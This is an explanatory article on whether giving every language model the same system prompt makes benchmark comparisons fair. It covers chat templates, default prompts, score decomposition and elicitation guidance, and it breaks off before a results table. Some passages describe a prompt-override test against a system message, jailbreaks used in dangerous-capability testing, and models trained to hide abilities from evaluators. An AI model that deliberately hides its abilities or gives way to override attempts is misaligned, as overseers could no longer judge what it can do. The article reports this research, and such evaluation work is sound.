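# Shared system prompts in comparing language models: what uniform prompting can and cannot guarantee

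## How a system prompt reaches a model

A system prompt is text that comes before a conversation with a language model and tells the model its role and rules. It is usually written by an application's developer, or by the evaluator when the model is being tested. The user normally doesn't see it. It can be one sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant," or thousands of words long.

Evaluators who compare language models often give every model the same system prompt and wrap each question in the same wording, a practice known as uniform prompting. They want differences in scores to reflect the models and not the instructions. But developers train their models differently, and two models can respond differently to the same words, so a common prompt may unintentionally favour one of them. Some evaluators accept that risk and keep one prompt for all models. Others fit a prompt to each model,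 run every model under many prompts, or use the default system prompt that each model's developer ships or recommends. Judging between these policies requires knowing what a model receives when an evaluator sends it a system prompt, and that varies more than the phrase "the same system prompt" suggests.

### From a question to a score

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, illustrates the stages of an evaluation with GPQA-Diamond, a very simple benchmark made up of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator's program inserts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt template, whose fixed wording may, for instance, ask the model to think step by step and finish with a single letter. The filled-in template becomes the user message, which in ordinary use contains what a person types. If the evaluator has chosen a system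 prompt, the program puts it in a separate system message before the user message. The same system prompt can be used with any benchmark, unlike the prompt template, which presents the task of one particular benchmark.

The program then sends both messages to the model, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The model can run on the evaluator's own machines or behind an online service. The program uses a pattern-matching rule to extract the letter from the model's answer, then compares it with the key. The score is the share of correct answers. Other benchmarks replace this last step with a suite of tests for computer code or with an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answer.

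### The chat template

A language model receives the system prompt and the rest of the conversation as a single sequence of tokens (the words, word fragments and special markers that make up its vocabulary), and all it does is continue that sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, explains how a conversation becomes such a sequence. The evaluator's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A chat template, a short piece of code that comes with the model, writes these messages out as one string, with control tokens around each message to mark where the turn begins, whose turn it is and where it ends. For most models, the template then adds the opening of an assistant turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

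Control tokens are separate from the tokens for ordinary text. Qwen's *核心概念* ("core concepts"), the documentation for Alibaba's family of open models, lists a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. Of these, 151,643 come from splitting up ordinary text, and three are control tokens that mark the start of a turn, the end of a turn and the end of a document. Each developer chooses its own markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts bracketed instruction markers around the user's words, while Zephyr-7B has a token for each role. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. An evaluator comparing models can therefore hold constant the text that goes into the templates, but not the full input.

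### One sentence in five models

The table shows what each of five open models receives through its template when the evaluator sends the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and when the evaluator sends none.

| Model | Input when the evaluator sends the sentence | Input when the evaluator sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | A system turn with the sentence alone | A system turn: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." |
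| Qwen3 | A system turn with the sentence alone | No system turn |
| Llama 3.1 | A system turn with a knowledge-cutoff line, a date line and then the sentence | A system turn with the cutoff and date lines |
| gpt-oss | A system turn with OpenAI's standard text, then a developer turn with the sentence under the heading "Instructions" | The system turn with OpenAI's standard text |
| Gemma 3 | No system turn; the sentence opens the first user message | The user message alone |

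Only the two Qwen models receive the sentence in a turn of its own with nothing added. Meta's documented format for Llama 3.1 puts two lines before it, one giving the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and the other giving today's date. The copy of the Llama template in SambaNova's *Chat templates* includes these lines unconditionally, so they appear whatever the evaluator sends. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, a user, yuchenlin, reported that an update to the template file had introduced the lines and that the silent prefix was causing "massive headaches". In another thread, *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, users found that "today" was stuck at 26 July 2024 although it was November. One of them pointed out that the caller can set the date, and another deleted the lines from the finished string. Two laboratories could therefore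 run the same Llama model with the same system prompt and give it different inputs, depending on when they downloaded the template and whether they had noticed the date.

In the format used by gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models from August 2025, what other formats call the system prompt goes into a second message with the role "developer". OpenAI (2025) reserves the system message for general information: the model's identity, the dates, the reasoning effort and the channels in which the model may write. The template file, in the version given by Carrigan in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, automatically fills in the system message with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI.", the current date and medium reasoning effort. It writes a developer message only if there are instructions or tools to put in it. If an evaluator opens with "You are an expert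 chemist", the model therefore receives that statement after OpenAI's own statement of the model's identity.

The first three generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, had no system role. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes two roles, user and model, and advises developers to put general instructions in the first user message. Software that sent a system message anyway could fail. In *TemplateError*, luogy reported that Gemma 1.1 stopped with the error "System role not supported". When wnma3mz asked for the reason in *tokenizer chat_template has no role system*, a member of the Gemma team replied that omitting the role simplified the team's own pipeline and was "not better or worse, per se". Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a system turn and new control tokens for Gemma 4. Comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 under one system prompt therefore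 also means comparing an instruction inside the user's message with an instruction outside it.

### When the evaluator sends no system prompt

Models can still receive different instructions when the evaluator omits the system prompt, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Qwen2.5 receives a default prompt containing a name, a maker and a request to be helpful. The template code in *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* uses the first message's content if that message has the system role, and otherwise writes the default. The evaluator's prompt therefore replaces Qwen2.5's default, while in Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss it is added to text that remains. Removing the Qwen2.5 default requires an explicit system message, which can be empty. An empty message gives the model an empty system turn, which still differs from the input Qwen3 gets without a system message.

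Default system prompts were common because they help a model answer questions such as "Who are you?", according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Qwen3 has no default prompt but can still name its maker. A model's default can also change after release. Moonshot AI removed the default system prompt on 29 January 2026 because it might confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour, according to the change log in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). A separate fix, bigmoyan's *fix-default-system-prompt*, corrected a Moonshot template that failed to add its default when a conversation had no earlier messages. Because default prompts can change scores, "no system prompt" identifies a test condition only if the model and its template version are also given.

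The system turn can also contain a setting that controls reasoning. Gemma 4 reasons before answering when its system turn includes a particular control token. In gpt-oss, a line of plain text in the system message sets reasoning to low, medium or high. Qwen3's template turns reasoning off outside the system turn, by inserting an empty block of thoughts at the start of the model's answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, without tools, scores 50.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. OpenAI's main results are for high effort, but the template defaults to medium, so an evaluator who supplies only the common system prompt will test a noticeably weaker gpt-oss than the one in OpenAI's headline figures.

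All this depends on the right template running, and sometimes it does not. *Chat Templates* explains that evaluators using lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation library, have to switch the chat template on. Serving software can also interfere. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces failures of the Kimi K2 model to a step that turned an empty message into a small data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as literal text. A forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, describes a download route that supplied Gemma 4 with a short generic template instead of its own. Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the reasons a model's score can differ between providers. It also found one provider that did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss correctly, so all three reasoning levels performed alike. When models use tools, a scaffold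 (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and action loop) adds further text.

### Why training matters

Besides using different markers, models treat system messages differently because each learns what a system message is from its developer's training examples. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to obey system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, using examples in which these conflicted. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user message tries to make it say the phrase anyway. OpenAI reports that the gpt-oss models generally did worse than its o4-mini on such tests, so even models from one company differ in how reliably they follow a system message.

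By contrast, an earlier version of Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* states that Gemma's training after pre-training included no system instructions, either in fine-tuning on example answers or in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For such a model, a rule in the system prompt is another sentence from the user, with no priority over a later sentence that contradicts it. This may hardly matter on a multiple-choice science test, where nothing in the question conflicts with "You are a helpful assistant." It matters far more when the system prompt forbids something that the user then asks for. In that case, a common prompt partly tests how each developer trained its model to rank instructions.

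### Which part of the prompt changes

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task. The term covers changes to the system prompt, such as adding "You are a helpful assistant." where there was nothing; to the task instruction, such as removing "think step by step" from the prompt template; and to the answer format, such as asking for a letter in any position instead of a final line with the word "Answer" and a letter.

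Published evaluation code often changes all of these at once. Epoch AI compared four libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompt templates, which differed in whether they asked the model to reason step by step and in how they told it to state the answer. Two of the libraries send no system message. Groq's library always sends "You are a helpful assistant." OpenAI's simple-evals sends that sentence to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long prompt to two Claude models, and no system message to reasoning models. Epoch AI also ran gpt-oss on the benchmark with various prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that spread could be due to chance, and because prompts and temperatures both varied, the effect of the system prompt alone can't be estimated from it.

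Most studies of prompt sensitivity vary the task instruction or the answer format and leave the system prompt unchanged. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in its main experiment. The researchers wrote ten related versions of each user request in the 541 test cases of IFEval, a benchmark of simple checkable instructions such as "write at least 400 words". Some versions only reworded the request, some added a harmless requirement, and some changed the requirement itself, for instance from at least 400 words to around 450. A model passed a case only if it satisfied all ten versions. Among the 46 models tested, the very small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop from ordinary accuracy to this stricter measure, at 61.8%. The drop for GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, was 18.3%.

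Those figures overstate sensitivity to wording alone, because only the plain rewordings keep the task fixed and requiring a model to pass all ten versions lowers any score short of perfect. GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 95.9%. If its errors had been independent across versions, it would have passed all ten about 66% of the time, a relative drop of 31%, which is larger than its actual drop. The change in ranking is more informative for comparing models, because Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th by ordinary accuracy and 7th on the stricter measure.

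Findings about reworded task instructions do not carry over directly to system prompts. A task instruction reaches every model inside the user's turn, but the handling of a system prompt depends on the model. It may be placed in a turn with special authority, follow a date and a statement of identity, replace a default prompt, or be put in the user's message.

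## The case for giving every model the same system prompt

If two models are tested under different system prompts, a gap between their scores could come from the models or from the prompts, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Using the same prompt removes part of that ambiguity. Supporters of uniform prompting can make this argument while accepting that the models still don't receive the same input, because chat templates and training differ.

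### Identical conditions

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is one of the plainest statements of the policy. Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index of nine evaluations, and its methodology has four principles. The company should test all models under "identical conditions", with consistent prompting, temperature and grading criteria. It should not penalise answers that follow the prompt's instructions. It should give clear instructions without worked examples, and it should disclose its prompt templates, criteria and limitations.

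The company applies this fairly strictly to system prompts. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, comes with a system prompt that asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt unchanged, or puts it at the start of the user message if a model does not support system prompts. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark the company has since retired, came with a generic system prompt and custom ones for certain models. Artificial Analysis left them all out.

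Other settings are less uniform. The company sets the temperature to 0 for models that do not reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the model's developer recommends another value. Reasoning models may also write as much as their developers allow, so the limit differs between models. Keeping the prompt fixed while letting some settings follow the developer's advice can be defended, because a recommended temperature is a single public number, while the endless range of possible prompts offers far more room for favouritism.

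Epoch AI uses an empty system prompt for all models in its benchmark runs. This avoids wording that happens to suit one of them, although some chat templates still add text.

Some tasks need at least a few words of explanation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. Its official leaderboard uses the same system prompt of five short sentences for every model, to allow "apples-to-apples comparisons". The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, that it must reply with an exact action, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It contains no advice on strategy.

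### The danger of tuning to the test

In some benchmarks, a scaffold supplies the prompts and tools. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation" and makes direct comparison difficult. Hill-climbing means adjusting the set-up and keeping whatever raises the score. An evaluator can do this by changing only the system prompt, which is another reason to give every model the same one.

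Some of the improvement found by such a search is luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a 198-question test is 77%, and an evaluator tries ten system prompts that are all equally good. Each run has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The best of two would be about 1.7 points too high, so trying ten prompts on one model and two on an equally accurate rival would give the first model a false lead of nearly 3 points on average. In practice, every run uses the same questions, so the errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but some of it remains. A common prompt chosen before anyone has seen the scores gives no model this advantage.

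A search can also produce a real gain that is weak evidence about the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people can raise a model's score on the benchmark by writing game-specific instructions into the scaffold, without improving the model at anything else, so the score partly measures their work. Hired researchers built scaffolds around three of the public games, and the paper reports results for two games outside those three. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without such a scaffold and 97.1% with it in a variant of one game, and 0.0% both ways in the other. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to unseen ones, but its own example is more mixed, since the scaffold helped in one of the two games. These scaffolds also changed much more than the system prompt, though a system prompt could contain the same kind of hint.

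Developers' freedom to choose their own set-up seems not to have distorted published scores much on one benchmark, the multiple-choice science test GPQA. For each developer, Epoch AI took the best model it had run on GPQA and compared the developer's own score with the result of its standardised runs. Most of the scores agreed closely, which suggested that systematic overstatement is rare. This is some evidence against the more suspicious version of the tuning argument. However, a short multiple-choice test offers less to tune than a long game does, so the finding may not extend to tasks where instructions can include strategy.

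### What a shared prompt cancels

Suppose that several models each answer the same test under several prompts. Each score can then be written as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + noise

The model effect is a model's average score over all prompts minus the overall mean. The prompt effect is a prompt's average score over all models minus the overall mean. The model-by-prompt interaction is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. It is positive when a model does better with a prompt than would be expected from the two averages. Noise is the difference between one run's score and the average over many runs of the same pair. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses the same decomposition for medical tasks, with scaffolds in place of prompts.

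Now take two models under the same prompt and subtract one score from the other. The overall mean appears in both scores and drops out. So does the prompt effect, since it is by definition the same for every model. What remains is:

A's score − B's score = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + noise

If a system prompt raises every model's score by five points, giving it to all of them doesn't change the differences between their scores. If it raises model A's score by five points and has no effect on model B's, sharing it removes only the prompt's average effect across the two models, and A keeps a five-point advantage from the prompt.

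A small example that ignores noise shows both cases. Model A scores 70 under prompt 1 and 74 under prompt 2, and model B scores 68 and 78.

| Model and prompt | Score | Overall mean | Model effect | Prompt effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompt 1 | 70 | 72.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| A, prompt 2 | 74 | 72.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| B, prompt 1 | 68 | 72.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
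| B, prompt 2 | 78 | 72.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

Model A leads by 2 points when both models get prompt 1, but B leads by 4 when both get prompt 2. This is a rank reversal, meaning that the higher-scoring model changes when only the prompt changes. The wording spread is the range of the difference over the set of prompts, here 6 points. B leads by 1 point on average over the two prompts, and all of the variation around that average comes from the interaction between model and prompt.

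An evaluator who gives A prompt 2 and B prompt 1 gets scores of 74 and 68, so A appears to lead by 6 points. The interactions happen to cancel in this pairing, so the whole error comes from the prompt effect. The easier prompt gives A a 7-point advantage, which turns a deficit of 1 into a lead of 6. The opposite pairing puts B ahead by 8. An evaluator who can assign prompts separately can therefore report anything from A leading by 6 to B leading by 8, a range of 14 points. Requiring the same prompt for both models limits that range to the 6 points of the wording spread.

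This guarantee holds however large the prompt effect is. One condition is that the prompts must be versions of the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which breaks down scores in a similar way, requires prompt variants to keep the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode the same. A pair of system prompts that set gpt-oss to low and high reasoning would fail this requirement because they change the model's reasoning level as well as the prompt text.

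The effects also depend on which prompts are in the set. Adding a third prompt would change the averages and every number in the table except the scores. The interaction of +1.5 is therefore not a fixed property of model A. The difference between two models under one prompt can be calculated without averaging across prompts, and it is the only thing that a single-prompt benchmark measures.

Interactions can also arise without any special fit between a model and a wording. If a clearer prompt halves every model's errors, a model at 60% accuracy rises to 80% and one at 90% rises to 95%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. This counts as an interaction in percentage points, even though both models' errors fell by the same proportion. An interaction of this kind can't reverse the models' order, which is one reason interactions matter less to a ranking than to a claim about how far apart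 two models are.

### How large the prompt effect is

Controlling a variable matters most when that variable has a large effect. Epoch AI compared four GPQA-Diamond set-ups that differ in both their prompts and their default temperatures: 0 in lm-evaluation-harness for models accessed through an online service, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's library, and 1.0 in the code for gpt-oss. If two models are scored with different libraries, the gap between their scores can therefore reflect several differences at once.

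In Epoch AI's re-test of gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80% across several settings, but the spread was not statistically significant. On a test this short, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 6-point gap between the best and worst settings is unsurprising. Epoch AI saw that much variation even when it repeated one implementation. It concludes that prompts usually matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, though they used to matter more.

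This is a reasonable reading, but the test could not have detected a small effect. Independent runs would need about 1,600 questions each for a true difference of 3 points to be two standard errors from zero. Leading models often differ by no more than 3 points, so a prompt effect too small for GPQA-Diamond to detect could still change which one ranks first. The re-test also cannot be used to estimate the interaction between model and prompt, because that requires at least two models and two prompts, and the re-test used only one model.

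On other tasks the prompt matters much more. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured how original the models' answers were. The choice of instructions explained 36% of the variance and the choice of model 41%. With effects that close in size, an evaluator who let the instructions differ between models could easily mistake one for the other. (The study divided up the variance of individual answers. In the average score over a large benchmark, much of the randomness between answers would disappear.)

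*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public sector work, found a smaller effect. Across three versions of the prompt, ranging from generic to specific, a typical model's overall score moved by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The top and bottom groups stayed separate under all three versions. Individual models still moved up or down by as many as seven places, but these moves happened in the middle of the ranking, where a change of 0.01 to 0.02 is enough to pass several other models.

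*MÖVE* provides evidence both for and against uniform prompting. All the models received each version of the prompt, so an effect that was the same for every model would have left their ranking unchanged. The changes in rank must come from interactions between model and prompt, or from noise. A shared prompt thus seems adequate for telling strong models from weak ones, but much less so for ranking those in between.

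*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) shows how an interaction can appear in models' answers. The study used 58 wordings of a user prompt that asked models to score research for originality, significance and rigour, and measured how well the scores matched a reference standard. The choice of model usually mattered more than the wording. But the models differed in whether they treated fractional scores as allowed. Out of 161,240 answers from each, DeepSeek R1 gave 7,427 fractional scores and Llama 4 Scout gave four. Llama 4 Scout sometimes gave a fraction such as 2.5 for one of the criteria but still gave a whole number overall. Both models had received the same prompts, so sharing the prompt could not have removed this difference.

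### When one party controls every prompt

In the two-model example, someone free to choose the prompts had a range of 14 points. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how such freedom can affect a real ranking. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find and group texts with similar meanings. These models don't hold conversations and have no system prompt in the usual sense. The researchers instead varied a short task instruction, about eight words long on average, that accompanies the text.

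The study tested six models on eleven datasets, with around 40 instructions for each dataset. Three language models wrote the instructions, and the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and judged them all acceptable. They then built hypothetical leaderboards. In the most extreme version, one model received its best instruction on each dataset while every other model received its worst. Any of the six could then take first place, including bge-small, which came last with the default instructions.

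Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this an upper bound. On the public leaderboard for such models, contributors can set the prompt for their own model but not for its competitors. The extreme version is more like a write-up or product announcement in which one party runs all the models and picks all the prompts. The six models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and all the texts were in English. Large conversational models may well be less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

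A milder version gave one model its best instructions and left the others with their defaults. In that setup, bge-large rose from fifth place to third, overtaking e5-large. That result looks less secure in the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly resampled the datasets and instructions. The average rank of bge-large improved only from 4.1 to 3.9, and e5-large stayed ahead at 3.1. Most of the instability came from giving competitors bad prompts, and much less from giving the favoured model a good one.

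This supports uniform prompting fairly directly, because a rule that all models share a prompt forbids exactly that manoeuvre. With 40 instructions and six models, the rule also cuts a party's choices on each dataset from 40⁶, or about four billion, to 40. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen draw another lesson, that benchmarks should test several prompts and report the spread, since a party with 40 options can still choose the one that favours its preferred model.

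### Who chooses the common prompt

Whoever writes the shared prompt will often have tried it on some model first. Suppose an evaluator tests several drafts on model A and keeps the one with the highest score. That draft is likely to have a high prompt effect, which cancels when every model gets the same prompt, but it is also likely to have a positive interaction with A, which doesn't. The evaluator may therefore favour A without intending to or noticing.

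Artificial Analysis developed its own prompt for multiple-choice questions, compared it with alternatives, and judges it to be clearer "and therefore fairer". This argument has some merit, because if a model fails only because the prompt left the answer format unclear, its score doesn't reflect its ability to answer the questions. Clear wording makes such failures less likely for every model. But wording that was clear enough for the models in those comparisons may not be clear enough for a model released a year later with different training.

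Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions by testing them on particular models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis therefore discourages comparing those models directly with ones that played no part in the selection, since the questions may be biased against the models used to filter them. A prompt developed on one model raises the same concern, though the bias probably favours that model.

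A fixed, published prompt can at least be inspected. Epoch AI once measured a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% (±3 points) on GPQA-Diamond, although the model's reported score was 65%. It suspected a difference in settings but could not identify it, and notes that evaluators often do not report their prompt or temperature. Epoch AI publishes its own task definitions and, for most of the benchmarks it runs, logs of the models' answers, so anyone who doubts one of its scores can look for the cause.

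This openness lets developers challenge a common set-up, as OpenAI did over the ARC-AGI-3 games in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI objected that this did not suit its models, which are trained to keep their reasoning and summarise long histories. When it enabled both, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The dispute concerned memory settings rather than the wording of the system prompt, but a shared prompt is open to the same objection, because someone has to choose it even if it is meant to be neutral. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, and recommended that people comparing models rely on evaluations that use the settings of its own products.

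The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, publishes its testing code and policy so that laboratories and the public can "audit our methods and hold us accountable". It kept its common set-up and added a separately labelled condition in which models may use their developers' own features for managing long conversations. *Tycho* (2026), a paper about an agent for the same games, dates the addition to September 2026, within about two months of OpenAI's post. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a newer OpenAI model, at the highest reasoning effort, scored 62.7% under the common set-up and 98.6% with the developer's features.

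These gains are very large, but they do not by themselves show that the common set-up was unfair to OpenAI. If every developer's model gained as much from keeping its reasoning, the old ranking would stand and only the level of the scores would be wrong. To show unfairness, someone would have to run a rival's model both ways and find that it gained less. The published code is a starting point for that test. Reading the system prompt is not enough, because finding out whether the set-up affects models differently requires running them.

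## The case for fitting the prompt to each model

A low score under a common prompt can mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the prompt failed to bring it out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science writes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt which doesn't work well on a model "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". An evaluator who wants to know what models can do may therefore look for a good prompt for each one and compare the models at their best. This is a form of capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, settings or tools to bring out what a model can do.

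Fitting the prompt to each model can still give different models the same prompt. In the earlier two-model example, both models do best with prompt 2 (74 for A and 78 for B).

### Distance from a model's best

Let C(A) and C(B) be the highest scores that models A and B would reach, noise aside, with any prompt in some agreed set. Call the distance between a model's score under a given prompt and its highest score its shortfall. Then:

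A's score − B's score = C(A) − C(B) − (A's shortfall − B's shortfall)

Under a shared prompt, the gap between the models' scores matches the gap between their best scores only if both fall short of their best by the same amount. Under prompt 1 in the example, A falls short by 4 points and B by 10, so A leads by 2 even though B's best score is 4 points higher. This is the same interaction between model and prompt, measured from each model's best score instead of its average.

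The formula also applies to fitted prompts, because no search is certain to find the best one. Fitting helps by shrinking both shortfalls, since small shortfalls can't differ by much. If a search brings both models within 1 point of their best, the error in the measured gap is at most 1 point. If it succeeds with one model and fails with the other, the comparison can be less accurate than under a common prompt.

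### Upper bounds on dangerous capabilities

Elicitation matters most when evaluators want an upper bound on a dangerous capability, such as helping with a cyberattack. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has the ability, at least in combination with that prompt. After a failure, another prompt may still work, and malicious users are free to look for one. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that evaluators who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what such users could get out of a model.

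Besides changing a prompt's wording, UK AISI gives the model a command line, generates several answers and keeps the best, and has several copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That figure covers elicitation techniques in general, so it is weak evidence of how much a better system prompt would achieve alone.

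Refusals are another reason to fit prompts to each model in this kind of test. A shared prompt may make one model refuse hazardous questions that another answers, so the scores partly reflect how developers trained their models to refuse. The International Network accepts that an evaluator seeking an upper bound may need to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. It asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and which jailbreaks they tried.

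How good a prompt evaluators should look for depends on who might use the model. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing resources. A prompt full of expert advice may raise a model's score mainly because of its author's knowledge, as the game-specific instructions for ARC-AGI-3 did. That help distorts a ranking of models, but it belongs in a risk assessment if a likely attacker could have written the same advice.

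Even the best prompt does not establish a true upper bound on a model's ability. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models that researchers had trained to hide an ability. Prompting revealed the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (further training) revealed it in the models designed to resist elicitation most strongly. New methods can also raise the estimate later, and UK AISI lists their discovery as one reason to retest a model.

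### What the official guidance asks for

The International Network brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, and refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents.

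The International Network says grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. But how strictly evaluators should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To find out what a model can do, they should elicit its best performance under the right conditions.

The guidance is less clear about when to keep prompts constant. Its example is a test of "whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model", which is puzzling because such a test has to vary either the prompt or the model. It also does not say which policy suits a general ranking, where readers want to know both what the models can do and that nobody favoured one of them.

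For evaluators who do adjust prompts, the International Network recommends splitting the test items into three sets with no items in common:

- The exploratory set contains perhaps two to five items. Evaluators experiment on these by hand and read the model's answers closely.
- The tuning set typically contains 70–80% of the items. Evaluators use it to choose between prompts and settings.
- The evaluation set contains the other 20–30%. Evaluators don't look at it until tuning is complete, and it alone supplies the reported score.

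The International Network calls failing to keep tuning data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

On a small benchmark, this split makes the final score much less precise. Of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, only 40 to 59 would remain for the evaluation set. For a model with a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error of the score would rise from 3 percentage points to between 5.5 and 6.7. This loss of precision could easily outweigh the fairness gained from a better prompt. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more, so large benchmarks can keep a much bigger share for the final score.

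The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like the draft, it recommends that evaluators weigh comparability against cost and against external validity, meaning here how closely the test resembles real use. NIST calls capability elicitation "performance optimisation". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026, described its practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. In early December 2026, the news page of NIST's AI centre still listed no final version.

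In its protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of tuning, and report negative results as well as positive ones. It calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Poor transfer is a good reason to fit prompts to each model. But if elicitation is partly a craft, a fitted comparison also depends on how much skill the evaluators applied to each model.

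The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 calls for signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods should minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and should match the abilities of potential misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. Examples include prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation during the test.

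Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the requirement does not cover the "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that developers run at intervals during a model's life. Appendix 3.2 also concerns the risk from a developer's own model. A developer can elicit that model's abilities thoroughly without running a rival's, so the EU's support for elicitation is not support for ranking models under different prompts.

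### Six models under five prompting methods

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fitting the prompt to each model changes the models' ranking. The Stanford researchers combined HELM, a public evaluation framework with its own leaderboards, and DSPy, software that treats the parts of a prompt as variables a program can change. They varied the task instruction, the layout and the worked examples before each question, but did not study the system prompt separately.

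The seven benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions across many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations), Medec (errors in clinical notes), and two sets of medical exam questions, HeadQA and MedBullets. Each had between 308 and 1,000 test questions.

Three of the five prompting methods gave every model the same prompt. The first, HELM's baseline, was a plain instruction without worked examples or a request to reason. The second put that instruction into DSPy's layout, and the third added a request to reason step by step. The other two, BFRS and MIPROv2, searched for a separate prompt for each model on each benchmark.

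BFRS, short for "bootstrap few-shot with random search", searches for useful worked examples. It runs the model on training questions and keeps the ones the model answers well enough, along with the answers. It then draws random sets of up to three examples, adds each set to the prompt and scores the model on separate validation questions. After 16 trials, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

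MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way but also searches for an instruction. A language model proposes instructions based on a summary of the dataset, the examples and the results of earlier trials. A Bayesian search then uses the scores so far to predict which pairings of instruction and examples will do well, and concentrates on those. The researchers gave it 13 trials. The table shows each model's average score over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

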